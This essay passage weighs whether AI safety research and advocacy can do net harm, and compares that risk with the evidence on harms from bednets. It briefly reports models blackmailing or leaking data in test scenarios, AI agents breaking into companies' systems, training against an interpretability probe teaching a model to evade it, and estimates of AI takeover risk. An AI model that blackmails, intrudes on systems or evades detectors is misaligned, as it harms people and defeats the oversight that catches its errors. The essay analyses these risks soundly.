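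The formula also describes the average project, but donors fund particular ones. RLHF, for example, probably had a far higher *B* than most safety research. The formula also assumes that the work advances safety. If a project teaches nobody anything useful about safety, even a small spillover makes it harmful on balance, so spillover is most worrying in projects whose safety benefit is doubtful.

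### Interpretability, evaluations and automated research

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a forum post, argues that developers who understand their models better will also improve them faster. In 2026, the company Goodfire proposed a specific way to use this understanding in training, which it calls intentional design. Developers would use interpretability tools to predict what a model would learn from a piece of training data, then adjust the training so that the model learns what they intend.

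Goodfire's first demonstration uses a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to spot when the model is making something up. The probe's readings then serve as a reward for training the model to do so less often. Like InstructGPT, a model that makes things up less is both safer and easier to sell. But the model may instead learn to make things up in ways the probe misses, which would leave researchers with a worse detector. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* discusses whether training against a detection method eventually makes the method less effective. One commenter replies that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards might be very helpful for making advanced AI safe.

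In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agree that techniques for using interpretability in training are immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet. Interpretability now has a plausible commercial use in training, but this is not evidence that it has already sped up frontier AI development. The techniques would do net harm only if labs adopted them widely and they either added a lot to capabilities or ruined detectors that would have caught something important.

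Evaluations, which test what models can do, raise a similar problem. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on projects to build better benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were soon using some of them to test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or cause pandemics. But if a computer can score a task automatically, developers can also train models on it. The risk depends on the task, because companies have a strong commercial reason to train models for long office tasks and almost none to train them to design pathogens. A benchmark would do net harm if it gave developers a training target they lacked and governments and safety teams learned little from it that they would act on.

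Spillover is hardest to avoid in automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to do safety research. Some people want to speed up progress on the AI skills that this work most needs, such as conceptual reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that general AI research probably has the same bottlenecks, including poor reasoning about messy concepts and unreliability on tasks with no clear right answer, so removing them would speed up both kinds of research.

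A critic of Open Philanthropy's technical grants adds that a system able to make a serious attempt at solving alignment may already be able to set off runaway progress in AI. If so, researchers need to know what to ask such a system before anyone builds it. Whether the research does more good than harm depends largely on how labs use the extra research ability. If they use nearly all of it to build stronger models, the research could easily do more harm than good.

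### People who move to capabilities work

AI safety funding also trains people, and some of them later work on capabilities. Open Philanthropy supports mentorship programmes such as MATS, which trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year. It has also funded Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. In April 2025 three people left Epoch AI to start the company Mechanize. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022.

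In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say they will build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI agents can learn to do whole jobs. They want to enable full automation of the economy as soon as possible. They think most of AI's value will come from ordinary work, which they say current models cannot do because the models are unreliable and lose track of long plans. They put the possible market at the roughly $60 trillion that workers around the world earn each year, and expect full automation to bring vast abundance and much higher living standards. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported the hostile reaction.

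For a donor who thinks faster AI is dangerous, this is a clear example of backfiring. Money meant to help people prepare for AI supported an organisation where the founders worked on measuring AI progress, and they now use closely related skills to speed it up. The founders do not accept that speed is the problem. If they are right about the benefits of automation, delay means losing large benefits, and their departure did some good. The effect of the funding also depends on what would have happened without Epoch AI. The founders might have gone straight to a frontier lab, or someone else might have started a similar company.

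The earlier formula gives a rough test for training programmes. It assumes that one extra capabilities researcher does *A* × *C* times as much harm as one extra safety researcher does good. With *A* at 10% and *C* at 10, a programme does net harm only if it adds more people to capabilities than to safety. With *A* at 1%, it would have to add more than ten times as many to capabilities as to safety. Participants in the debate also expected diminishing returns in a field as crowded as capabilities. One estimate was that 10% more researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%. But a founder can have far more influence than an average researcher, so one departure to start a company like Mechanize may matter more than a dozen ordinary ones.

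### Safetywashing

Safety research can also do harm by making AI look safer than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as presenting capability improvements as safety advances. They tested how easily this could happen by measuring whether models with greater general capabilities also score better on safety benchmarks.

They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

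| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests worded to get round safeguards | −31% |
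| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with an 80% correlation with capabilities is barely distinct from a capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants.

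A high correlation suggests that larger models will largely solve a problem anyway, which makes a grant wasteful, but it does not show that research on the problem does harm. A technique may still make a particular model safer. For instance, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, can be a good way to compare techniques on one model, though across different models it mostly ranks them by accuracy.

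Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, overlooks this distinction. The paper formally models a fund for alignment research in which part of each dollar improves safety and the rest speeds up capabilities. If the share that speeds up capabilities is large enough, a bigger fund does more harm. That reasoning is sound, but Kapelko measures this share by the same kind of correlation that Ren and colleagues calculated, which compares finished models and does not show how much of a research grant advances capabilities.

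Later work gives a more mixed picture. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. On one, R-Judge, a program that labelled everything unsafe would score 0.69 on the main measure, higher than five models that could partly tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company could look good by choosing which score to publish. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more general knowledge tended to blackmail or leak information more often.

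Those models came out in 2024 and 2025. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a more favourable trend. In its account, more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, a company could truthfully report that its new model scores better on safety than the last one, even though the new model is more dangerous.

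False reassurance does net harm only if someone acts on it. For example, a regulator might drop a rule, or a lab might release a model it would otherwise have held back. Those decision-makers would also have to be better informed without the benchmark. If they would otherwise have relied on the company's word, even a flawed benchmark may help.

### Safer models that more people deploy

Even partly justified reassurance can do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful?* points out that companies have two reasons not to deploy a very dangerous system: its failures would make it unprofitable, and the people in charge do not want to die. Safety research can weaken both reasons without removing the danger.

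Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if a company deploys it, and the company is 50% likely to do so, making the overall risk 5%. A new safety technique cuts the 10% chance to 6%, but the company is now 90% likely to deploy the model, so the overall risk rises to 5.4%. These numbers are invented, but any safety technique raises the overall risk if it increases the chance of deployment by a larger factor than it reduces the danger from deployment. This is most likely when the technique fixes the visible failures and leaves the rare, severe ones.

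Critics raised a similar concern about RLHF, which can train a model to stop behaving in ways that look bad while leaving bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano replied that companies could hide most of the visible problems by cruder means anyway, and that it was too optimistic to expect superficial failures to force them to find deeper solutions. His reply is stronger when a lab will deploy its model regardless than when a government or a worried board could still stop it.

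Other safety research may never reach the labs that need it most. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that, without regulation, only cautious labs will adopt expensive new safeguards, and that doing so will make them fall behind reckless ones. The post says its weakest premise may be that cautious labs develop capabilities more slowly, and Anthropic's lead is evidence against that premise.

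This objection and the spillover objection are also hard to make about the same technique. Reckless labs will also want a technique that makes models more useful, while one that mainly takes time and money will not speed up the field. A safeguard of the second kind does net harm only if it slows careful labs enough for a more reckless lab to take the lead, and that lab's extra recklessness adds more danger than the safeguard removes.

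### Control methods in the wrong hands

A control method can also do harm when it works as intended, because it makes an AI system do what its operator wants, and the operator may want to seize power. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mainly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Another group could use the same steps to fit a model to its own preferences.

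Someone who wants to take over a country has usually needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems that did the same work without refusing would remove that obstacle. A would-be dictator would have particular reason to want a reliable way to control these systems, since they would be of little use in a coup if they might turn on their owner. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that people could also use the field's tools to remove a model's safety mechanisms.

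Suppose that without a new control method there is a 10% chance that AI systems take over and a 5% chance that a small group of people uses them to take over. With the method, the chances are 6% and 8%. The total falls from 15% to 14%, so the method helps if both outcomes are equally bad. It does net harm only if a human takeover is more than a third worse than an AI takeover, because it lowers the chance of an AI takeover by four percentage points and raises the chance of a human one by three. Someone who thinks AI systems are unlikely to escape control anyway will see a smaller benefit and should worry more about who controls the systems.

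Research that makes models refuse harmful requests gives some protection against misuse by customers, but little against misuse by the people who run the training, since they can train the refusals away. More direct protections against developers include outside inspections, legal limits on what developers may order an AI system to do, and methods for detecting a model's hidden loyalty to one person. A donor worried about misuse by developers can fund these instead of general control research.

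## Public warnings and policy campaigns that may backfire

Outside inspections and legal limits on developers need political support, so some AI safety funding pays for public warnings, policy research and lobbying. Critics think this work can backfire. Warnings about AI's enormous power may attract to AI the investors and governments that campaigners hoped to restrain. Campaigns may also turn politicians against AI safety, or succeed in getting rules passed that make things worse.

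### Warnings as advertising

In early September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the people building AI of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within a decade at over 10%. Some critics saw this as marketing. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such predictions generate press and impress investors.

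Critics argue that companies warn about AI to sell their products, and also that even sincere warnings speed up the AI race. A donor has more reason to worry about the second charge, because a nonprofit that warns about AI has no product to sell but could still draw money into the industry.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the charge that AI companies warn of danger to sell their products, which he says would be a very stupid plot. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He points to Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. He also notes that in 2013, before working in technology,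 Dario Amodei was already discussing whether superintelligence would destroy humanity.

This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the danger to raise their share prices, but weaker evidence about why a company publicises a danger it believes in. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can also work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it, because customers will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when the warnings peaked. Still, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by resigning, which suggests that the resignation was not meant as promotion.

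Alexander's argument does not address the charge about sincere warnings, and some of his evidence supports it. In 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Four years later he helped found another competitor. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He argues that people use their belief in the danger to justify developing powerful AI, on the grounds that worse people will develop it if conscientious people do not.

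There is little evidence that public warnings still speed up AI development. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that the AI safety community had created the race, and mentioned a Peking University professor who told a Communist Party conference that China must go all-in to beat the United States. But the commenter blamed this on ChatGPT, which was a product rather than a warning. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause. But Microsoft had already committed billions to OpenAI that January, so investors had better evidence of AI's promise than the letter.

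Governments are a harder case, because an official who believes that AI could decide a war may want to get it first. But the Trump administration wants the United States to dominate AI and dismisses the warnings as a hoax, so they do not seem to be the reason it wants to race. Warnings probably sped up AI most between 2010 and 2015, when they reached several of the labs' founders and early backers. Investors in 2026 would learn little from another warning.

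Another complaint is that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. The public, at least, seems able to worry about both. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), 84% of American voters saw AI as a threat to workers and 62% worried that it could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

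### The attacks on effective altruism in September 2026

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of several frontier labs called for slower progress. President Trump responded with social media posts on 14 September. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and compared them to the investigation into his links with Russia. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference. Trump assured the audience that robots would not be taking over.

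Officials then attacked effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

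The following week, a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the memo accused the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. The memo named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is married to Karnofsky, among the people who built the movement's network.

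People in the technology industry amplified the attacks. David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises Trump, had been calling AI safety groups a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his co-hosts suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated operation timed for the midterm elections. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups spread this story on social media, though it acknowledges that many groups warning about AI are well funded. Marcus thinks Coxon's prediction is wrong, but he objected to false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and to an unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative.

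Effective altruism also drew criticism from the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth.

The attacks have not visibly turned the public against regulation. Support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter rules. Nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI in Rasmussen Reports' late-September *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

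It is less clear whether the attacks made people more worried. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) suggests that they did, citing a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. But Politico published that poll two days after Trump's posts, too soon to measure their effect. In *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Lange (2026) gives a better comparison. In mid-September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The alarming news that provoked Trump could explain this small rise.

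The polls also show a partisan divide, which is bad news for advocates. Democrats support regulation more than Republicans do, by 13 points in one October poll and 19 in the other, and Rasmussen found that voters favour Democrats on the issue. This gives Republican politicians some reason to treat regulation as a Democratic cause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that Americans are split over slowing down if it means falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters are especially keen to stay ahead.

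Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) reported strong support from both parties in July for a federal agency to regulate AI, but the autumn polls asked different questions, so it is hard to tell whether the gap between the parties widened in September. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that the public had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

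### Would the opposition have come anyway?

The September attacks were set off by a resignation, the chief executives' statements, and AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, not directly by funded advocacy. The administration had also opposed AI rules long before then. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Forlini reports that his administration fears losing ground to China and damaging a stock market that AI shares have lifted. Both are reasons to resist regulation no matter who proposes it. Companies, too, usually fight costly rules, whether or not they can blame a philosophy for them.

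By January 2025, donors had been paying for AI policy work for years. Open Philanthropy had funded fellows who advised Congress on AI. It had also supported a group whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that much of the industry fought and the governor vetoed in 2024. Some of the hostility to later proposals may have been a reaction to these efforts.

The funding gave opponents a target. The memo could present AI safety as the project of one small network because one network had paid for much of the field and had family ties to a leading lab. If the field had had more varied funders and spokespeople, its opponents would have had to argue more about AI and less about the funders' other causes, such as shrimp welfare.

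Even if advocacy caused some of the backlash, a policy grant does net harm this way only if rules end up weaker than they would have been without advocacy. At the federal level, there were few rules for a backlash to weaken, since Congress had passed no law regulating AI by October 2026. About two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump announced that several large developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, although the agreements set no penalty for breaking them.

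State laws are more exposed to a backlash. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. If a future Congress passed such a ban in reaction to safety campaigns, it could also block state rules on matters such as deepfakes that would have existed without any AI safety funding, and the campaigns would then clearly have done net harm.

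The backlash could also reach proven aid, because the memo's complaint about putting foreigners before citizens applies to bednets at least as well as to AI research. Malaria charities might then be harmed by a dispute about AI. This is speculative, but the movement's opponents don't separate the two kinds of giving the way a donor comparing them normally does.

People who fear AI disagree about whether dramatic resignations are worth the hostility they provoke. Alexander opposes a strategy centred on quitting the labs and raising the alarm, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says such resignations obviously work. They may well have drawn attention to AI. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in October.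 Inflation and the cost of living were at 61%, so politicians can still safely ignore AI.

### Rules that protect incumbents

A campaign that succeeds may still lead to a bad law. In September 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason published Matthew Petti's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*. Petti argues that would-be regulators, including industry leaders, are pushing to keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He says that banning uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of the technology it needs to defend itself against harmful uses.

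Petti cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by Kokotajlo and others, as an example of what the movement wants. In the happier scenario, the American government brings every lab under presidential control and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. This is poor evidence of what advocates want, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the scenarios as forecasts and said they did not endorse many of the choices in them. Rules can still produce a monopoly that nobody intended, however.

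Safety rules with fixed costs can burden small developers more than large ones. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate by Scott Alexander that safety rules add at most 1–2% to training costs, which could be right for the largest developers but far too low for small ones.

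Large companies may also seek such rules deliberately, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *The Federal AI Moat*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier, makes this charge against a proposal by two former White House advisers, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, to require independent audits of developers' safety claims. It alleges that Anthropic is behind the proposal.

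New York's RAISE Act shows how lawmakers can limit the damage to small companies. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed a milder version that December, with maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million.

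The 2025 RAISE bill had a $100 million threshold, so a start-up with a $10 million model would have had no new duties. If anything, the bill favoured newcomers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of Anthropic, accuses the company's co-founder Jack Clark of falsely claiming that RAISE would hurt small companies. The accusation looks fair given the threshold. The post also alleges that Anthropic opposed whistleblower protections and independent regulatory agencies. If that is true, Anthropic was not simply promoting strict rules to shut out competitors.

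A company can capture regulation more quietly by welcoming it in general while lobbying to weaken each bill. A donor who helps pass the weakened law may leave voters believing the problem is under control.

The threshold does less to protect openness. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. They cannot recall the weights or stop users from removing the safeguards, so a duty to hold back risky models burdens them more than companies that keep their weights private. Petti's objection has some force against that duty in the 2025 bill, but little against the duty to publish a safety plan.

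Some advocates may have underestimated these problems. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe had thought little about how regulatory capture might make one more likely. Another participant replied that nearly all the policy people they regularly talked to could name ways for regulation to do net harm, such as governments handling alignment worse than companies. But people who spend millions of dollars on a campaign should be able to do more than name its dangers.

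### Centralising AI or spreading it

Even a well-designed rule that no company has captured may do harm by changing how many people control powerful AI. Suppose each developer of a dangerous system independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by accident or by letting criminals use the system. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 3% with three developers and about 26% with 30. This is the basic argument for limiting who can build or hold such systems.

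The main argument for spreading advanced AI across more developers is that three are easier than 30 for a government to seize or for one ambitious person to dominate. If nobody else has comparable AI, nobody can check whoever controls it. Wider access may also make each accident less harmful, since more people can find flaws and build defences. The calculation above leaves out this effect, which depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same AI.

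Views on this depend heavily on how dangerous someone expects AI to become, and how soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes two natural reactions in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). People who expect something like another industrial revolution want all of humanity to share it, while those who think AI could destroy the world within three years want its builders to stop. Buterin is uncomfortable with a third position, common in the labs, that the good developers should race ahead of the bad ones.

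He criticises Alexander for wanting to keep a version of this open as "plan C". Under this plan, careful companies would build powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Buterin considers this equivalent to an openly nationalistic plan to win the race. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Alexander would prefer a global pause, so the dispute is partly about what to do if no pause comes. Plan C relies on those in the lead remaining careful once they have power over everyone else, and people who fear tyranny doubt that they would.

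Even people who agree on what many AI policies would do disagree about whether they would do more good than harm. Merging the labs into a national project, licensing a handful of developers and banning the release of model weights would probably all reduce misuse but also concentrate power. A funder who is confidently wrong about which danger is greater could do a lot of damage by supporting any of them. Publication requirements, whistleblower protection and outside inspection carry less of this risk, because they leave the number of developers roughly unchanged and make powerful ones easier to check.

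### Policies that advocates count as successes

Advocates can point to laws of this less divisive kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anyone can check whether a company has published its plan, but it is much harder to know whether the law has prevented any harm. Several labs had already published similar plans voluntarily, so the law's main added effect may be to make it harder for them to stop. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, so it has no record yet.

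American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022, probably had a larger effect. Philanthropy had some part in them, since Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a research centre at Georgetown University that studied such controls, and several of the centre's staff joined the Biden administration. Officials might have imposed the restrictions without the centre, because they also had military reasons. According to Strange Loop Canon's summary, Alexander estimates that America could have anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times China's computing power, depending on export policy.

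How such an advantage would affect safety is less certain than how large it is. American labs with a long lead could slow down and test their models without falling behind, or they could use the lead to build more dangerous ones sooner. The restrictions also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and may make the two governments less willing to agree on limits. They concentrate control of AI in the United States too, so a donor who fears an American monopoly more than a close race could count them as a harm.

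## How often bednets and deworming do harm

Researchers have run more than 20 randomised trials of insecticide-treated nets, but nobody can run one of export controls on computer chips. Premise 2, that proven aid rarely does net harm, therefore rests on better evidence than premise 1. Trials can still miss harms that take years to appear or that fall on people outside the study.

Aid does leave some people worse off. A trader who sells nets may lose customers when a charity gives nets away, and a few small children have choked to death on deworming tablets. Premise 2 is only that such harms rarely outweigh the benefits.

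### What the trials of nets found

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) relies mainly on a 2018 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. The review covers 23 randomised trials from 1985 to 2002. In the five that counted child deaths and compared treated nets with no nets, distributing nets cut deaths among children under five by 17% (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%). An earlier edition of the review, cited in *Essential interventions for child health*, estimated that nets saved about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

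The 17% figure covers deaths from every cause, so it already accounts for any children killed by fire or poisoning from the nets during the trials. GiveWell found two studies that reported injuries and deaths from net fires. But it has heard little about the problem from governments or health agencies, even though 2.5 billion treated nets were distributed between 2004 and 2021.

Evidence from outside trials also suggests that nets save children's lives. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) used household surveys from many countries and found substantially lower child mortality where net coverage had grown. Eisele and Steketee (2011), in *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs and Achieve What the Clinical Trials Predicted*, took this as confirmation of the trials. *Effect of Investment in Malaria Control on Child Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives a lower estimate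 of 0.625 lives saved per 1,000 extra nets. This is far below 5.5, partly because it counts all nets handed out, whether or not they were used, and only deaths attributed to malaria. The lower estimate is a reason to expect less good from nets, but it isn't evidence that they do harm.

The trials' main weakness is that they were short. As *bednets 4 longer malaria studies* points out, the control groups got nets after a year or two, so later follow-ups could no longer compare children with nets to children without them. Children build up immunity by catching malaria, so nets might postpone some deaths instead of preventing them. GiveWell takes 4% off its estimate for this risk. In 2022 a team led by Günther Fink reported on more than 6,000 Tanzanians first visited as small children about 20 years earlier. Those who had usually slept under treated nets were about 40% less likely to have died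 by adulthood, and their death rate after age five was no higher than the others'. Families chose whether to use nets, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, but a large rebound in deaths should have been visible.

### Insecticide resistance

Most treated nets carry a pyrethroid, a kind of insecticide that African mosquitoes have become much better at surviving since the trials. GiveWell's calculation for Uganda shows how much protection this could cost. It attributes 27% of a net's original protection to the physical barrier and 73% to the insecticide, and estimates that the insecticide now kills 38% as many mosquitoes as it did in the trials. A standard net therefore gives

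0.27 + (0.73 × 0.38) ≈ 55%

of its original protection, a loss of 45%. Across the countries GiveWell examined, the loss ranges from 22% to 62%.

Newer nets avoid much of this loss. Some contain piperonyl butoxide (PBO), a chemical that makes it harder for mosquitoes to break down the insecticide. GiveWell estimates that the loss in Uganda is only 4% where PBO works well against the local mosquitoes. It thinks PBO nets outperform standard ones in about 82% of the country, which brings the average loss there to 11%. In the worst-affected country, the loss is around 50% even with PBO.

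Other nets add a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr. In a Tanzanian trial published in 2022, children in areas that received these nets had 44% fewer malaria cases over two years than those in areas with standard nets, and a trial in Benin found a similar reduction. An older GiveWell page, *Insecticide Resistance and Malaria Control*, noted that there were no high-quality field studies of how resistance affects nets, partly because it would be unethical to leave a control group without nets. The newer trials avoided that problem by giving their control groups standard nets.

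So far, resistance has made nets less useful without making their users worse off than people without nets. Resistance would harm other people if widespread use of nets made an insecticide they needed ineffective. GiveWell accepts that nets probably contribute to future resistance but leaves this effect out of its estimate. Billions of nets and a great deal of crop spraying already drive resistance, so a single grant adds very little. The same is true of every funder's grant, but together the grants do matter.

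### Fishing with nets

Some people use bednets to catch fish. The small holes trap young fish before they can breed, and the insecticide may poison other animals in the water. The New York Times reported on the practice in 2015. *Why is it so hard to know if you're helping?* describes a later dispute in which the investor Marc Andreessen used research on the practice to attack net distribution.

Critics and defenders disagree widely about how common it is for people to fish with bednets. A 2019 paper by Jones and Unsworth called fishing "a primary use" of the nets. *Mosquito Net Fishing* traces this claim to an earlier paper and argues that the earlier paper's research could not support it. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated that people use 1.2% of nets for fishing, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Should we be worried about mosquito net fishing?*. After a longer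 investigation, GiveWell (2025) estimated that 0.1–0.5% of people in a target area will ever fish with a distributed net. Some of them will do so only after the net is too worn to protect against mosquitoes.

Fishing with treated bednets is much more common in some places than it is on average. In one survey on the Tanzanian shore of Lake Tanganyika, over 80% of households had done it. GiveWell modelled such a "hot spot" separately, assuming that all fishers there use the nets and that the fishery is already under strain. To compare benefits with harms, it converted both into an equivalent number of deaths of children under five.

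| For every million people a campaign targets | Overall | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers who use the nets | 25% | 100% |
| Years of effective protection per child | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| Benefit, in child deaths averted | 882 | 529 |
| Harm from fishing, in child deaths caused | 2 | 182 |
| Benefit minus harm | 880 | 347 |

In the hot spot, fish stocks fall by about 35% for five years. People there get a fifth of their protein from fish and replace only half of what they lose, so acute malnutrition rises enough to kill 72 children. GiveWell doubles that figure to account for lost income and harm to older people, then adds a quarter for other damage, such as exposure to chemicals. Most of the loss still comes from people taking nets out of the bedroom early. A donor who counts each harm twice would still fund the campaign (529 − 364 = 165), but one who counts each harm three times would not.

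These numbers are much less certain than the ones for malaria. Nobody has compared fish catches in places with and without net campaigns, so GiveWell relied on models of fish populations and on guesses. It thinks campaigns could plausibly do more harm than good in hot spots, although its best guess is that they do not. It cannot reliably identify hot spots beforehand, but thinks they account for fewer than one in 200 distributions. GiveWell may also have overestimated the harm, because it counts none of the benefits that Rethink Priorities' *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries* lists, such as extra protein and income, and more independence for women who take up fishing.

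Effective Altruism New Zealand cites interviews in a Zambian community where traditional leaders blamed fishing with bednets for the decline of their fishery but still insisted that bednet distributions continue, because malaria was worse.

All these calculations count only effects on people. *Is mosquito net fishing really net positive* objects that the nets may cause billions of fish to die painfully, which could change whether bednets do good overall. That depends on how those fish would otherwise have lived and died, and on how much of the catch other fishing gear would have taken. A donor who gives fish substantial moral weight can't take premise 2 for granted.

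### Net sellers, neighbours and health workers

In *Dead Aid* (2009), the economist Dambisa Moyo gave the best-known version of the complaint that free bednets hurt local businesses. She imagined an African net-maker with ten employees who goes bankrupt when foreigners flood the market with free nets. A few years later, those nets are torn and nobody local is making new ones.

Such losses are possible, but poor families buy few nets anyway. In a Kenyan experiment that GiveWell cites, raising the price from nothing to $0.60 reduced the share of people who took a net by 60 percentage points. GiveWell's best guess is that about 20% of people would obtain a net without a mass campaign, some of them free from a clinic. There is also some evidence against the worry that free nets teach people never to pay. In another Kenyan experiment, by the economist Pascaline Dupas, families that had received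 a heavily subsidised net were more willing to buy a second one a year later, apparently because they had learned that nets work.

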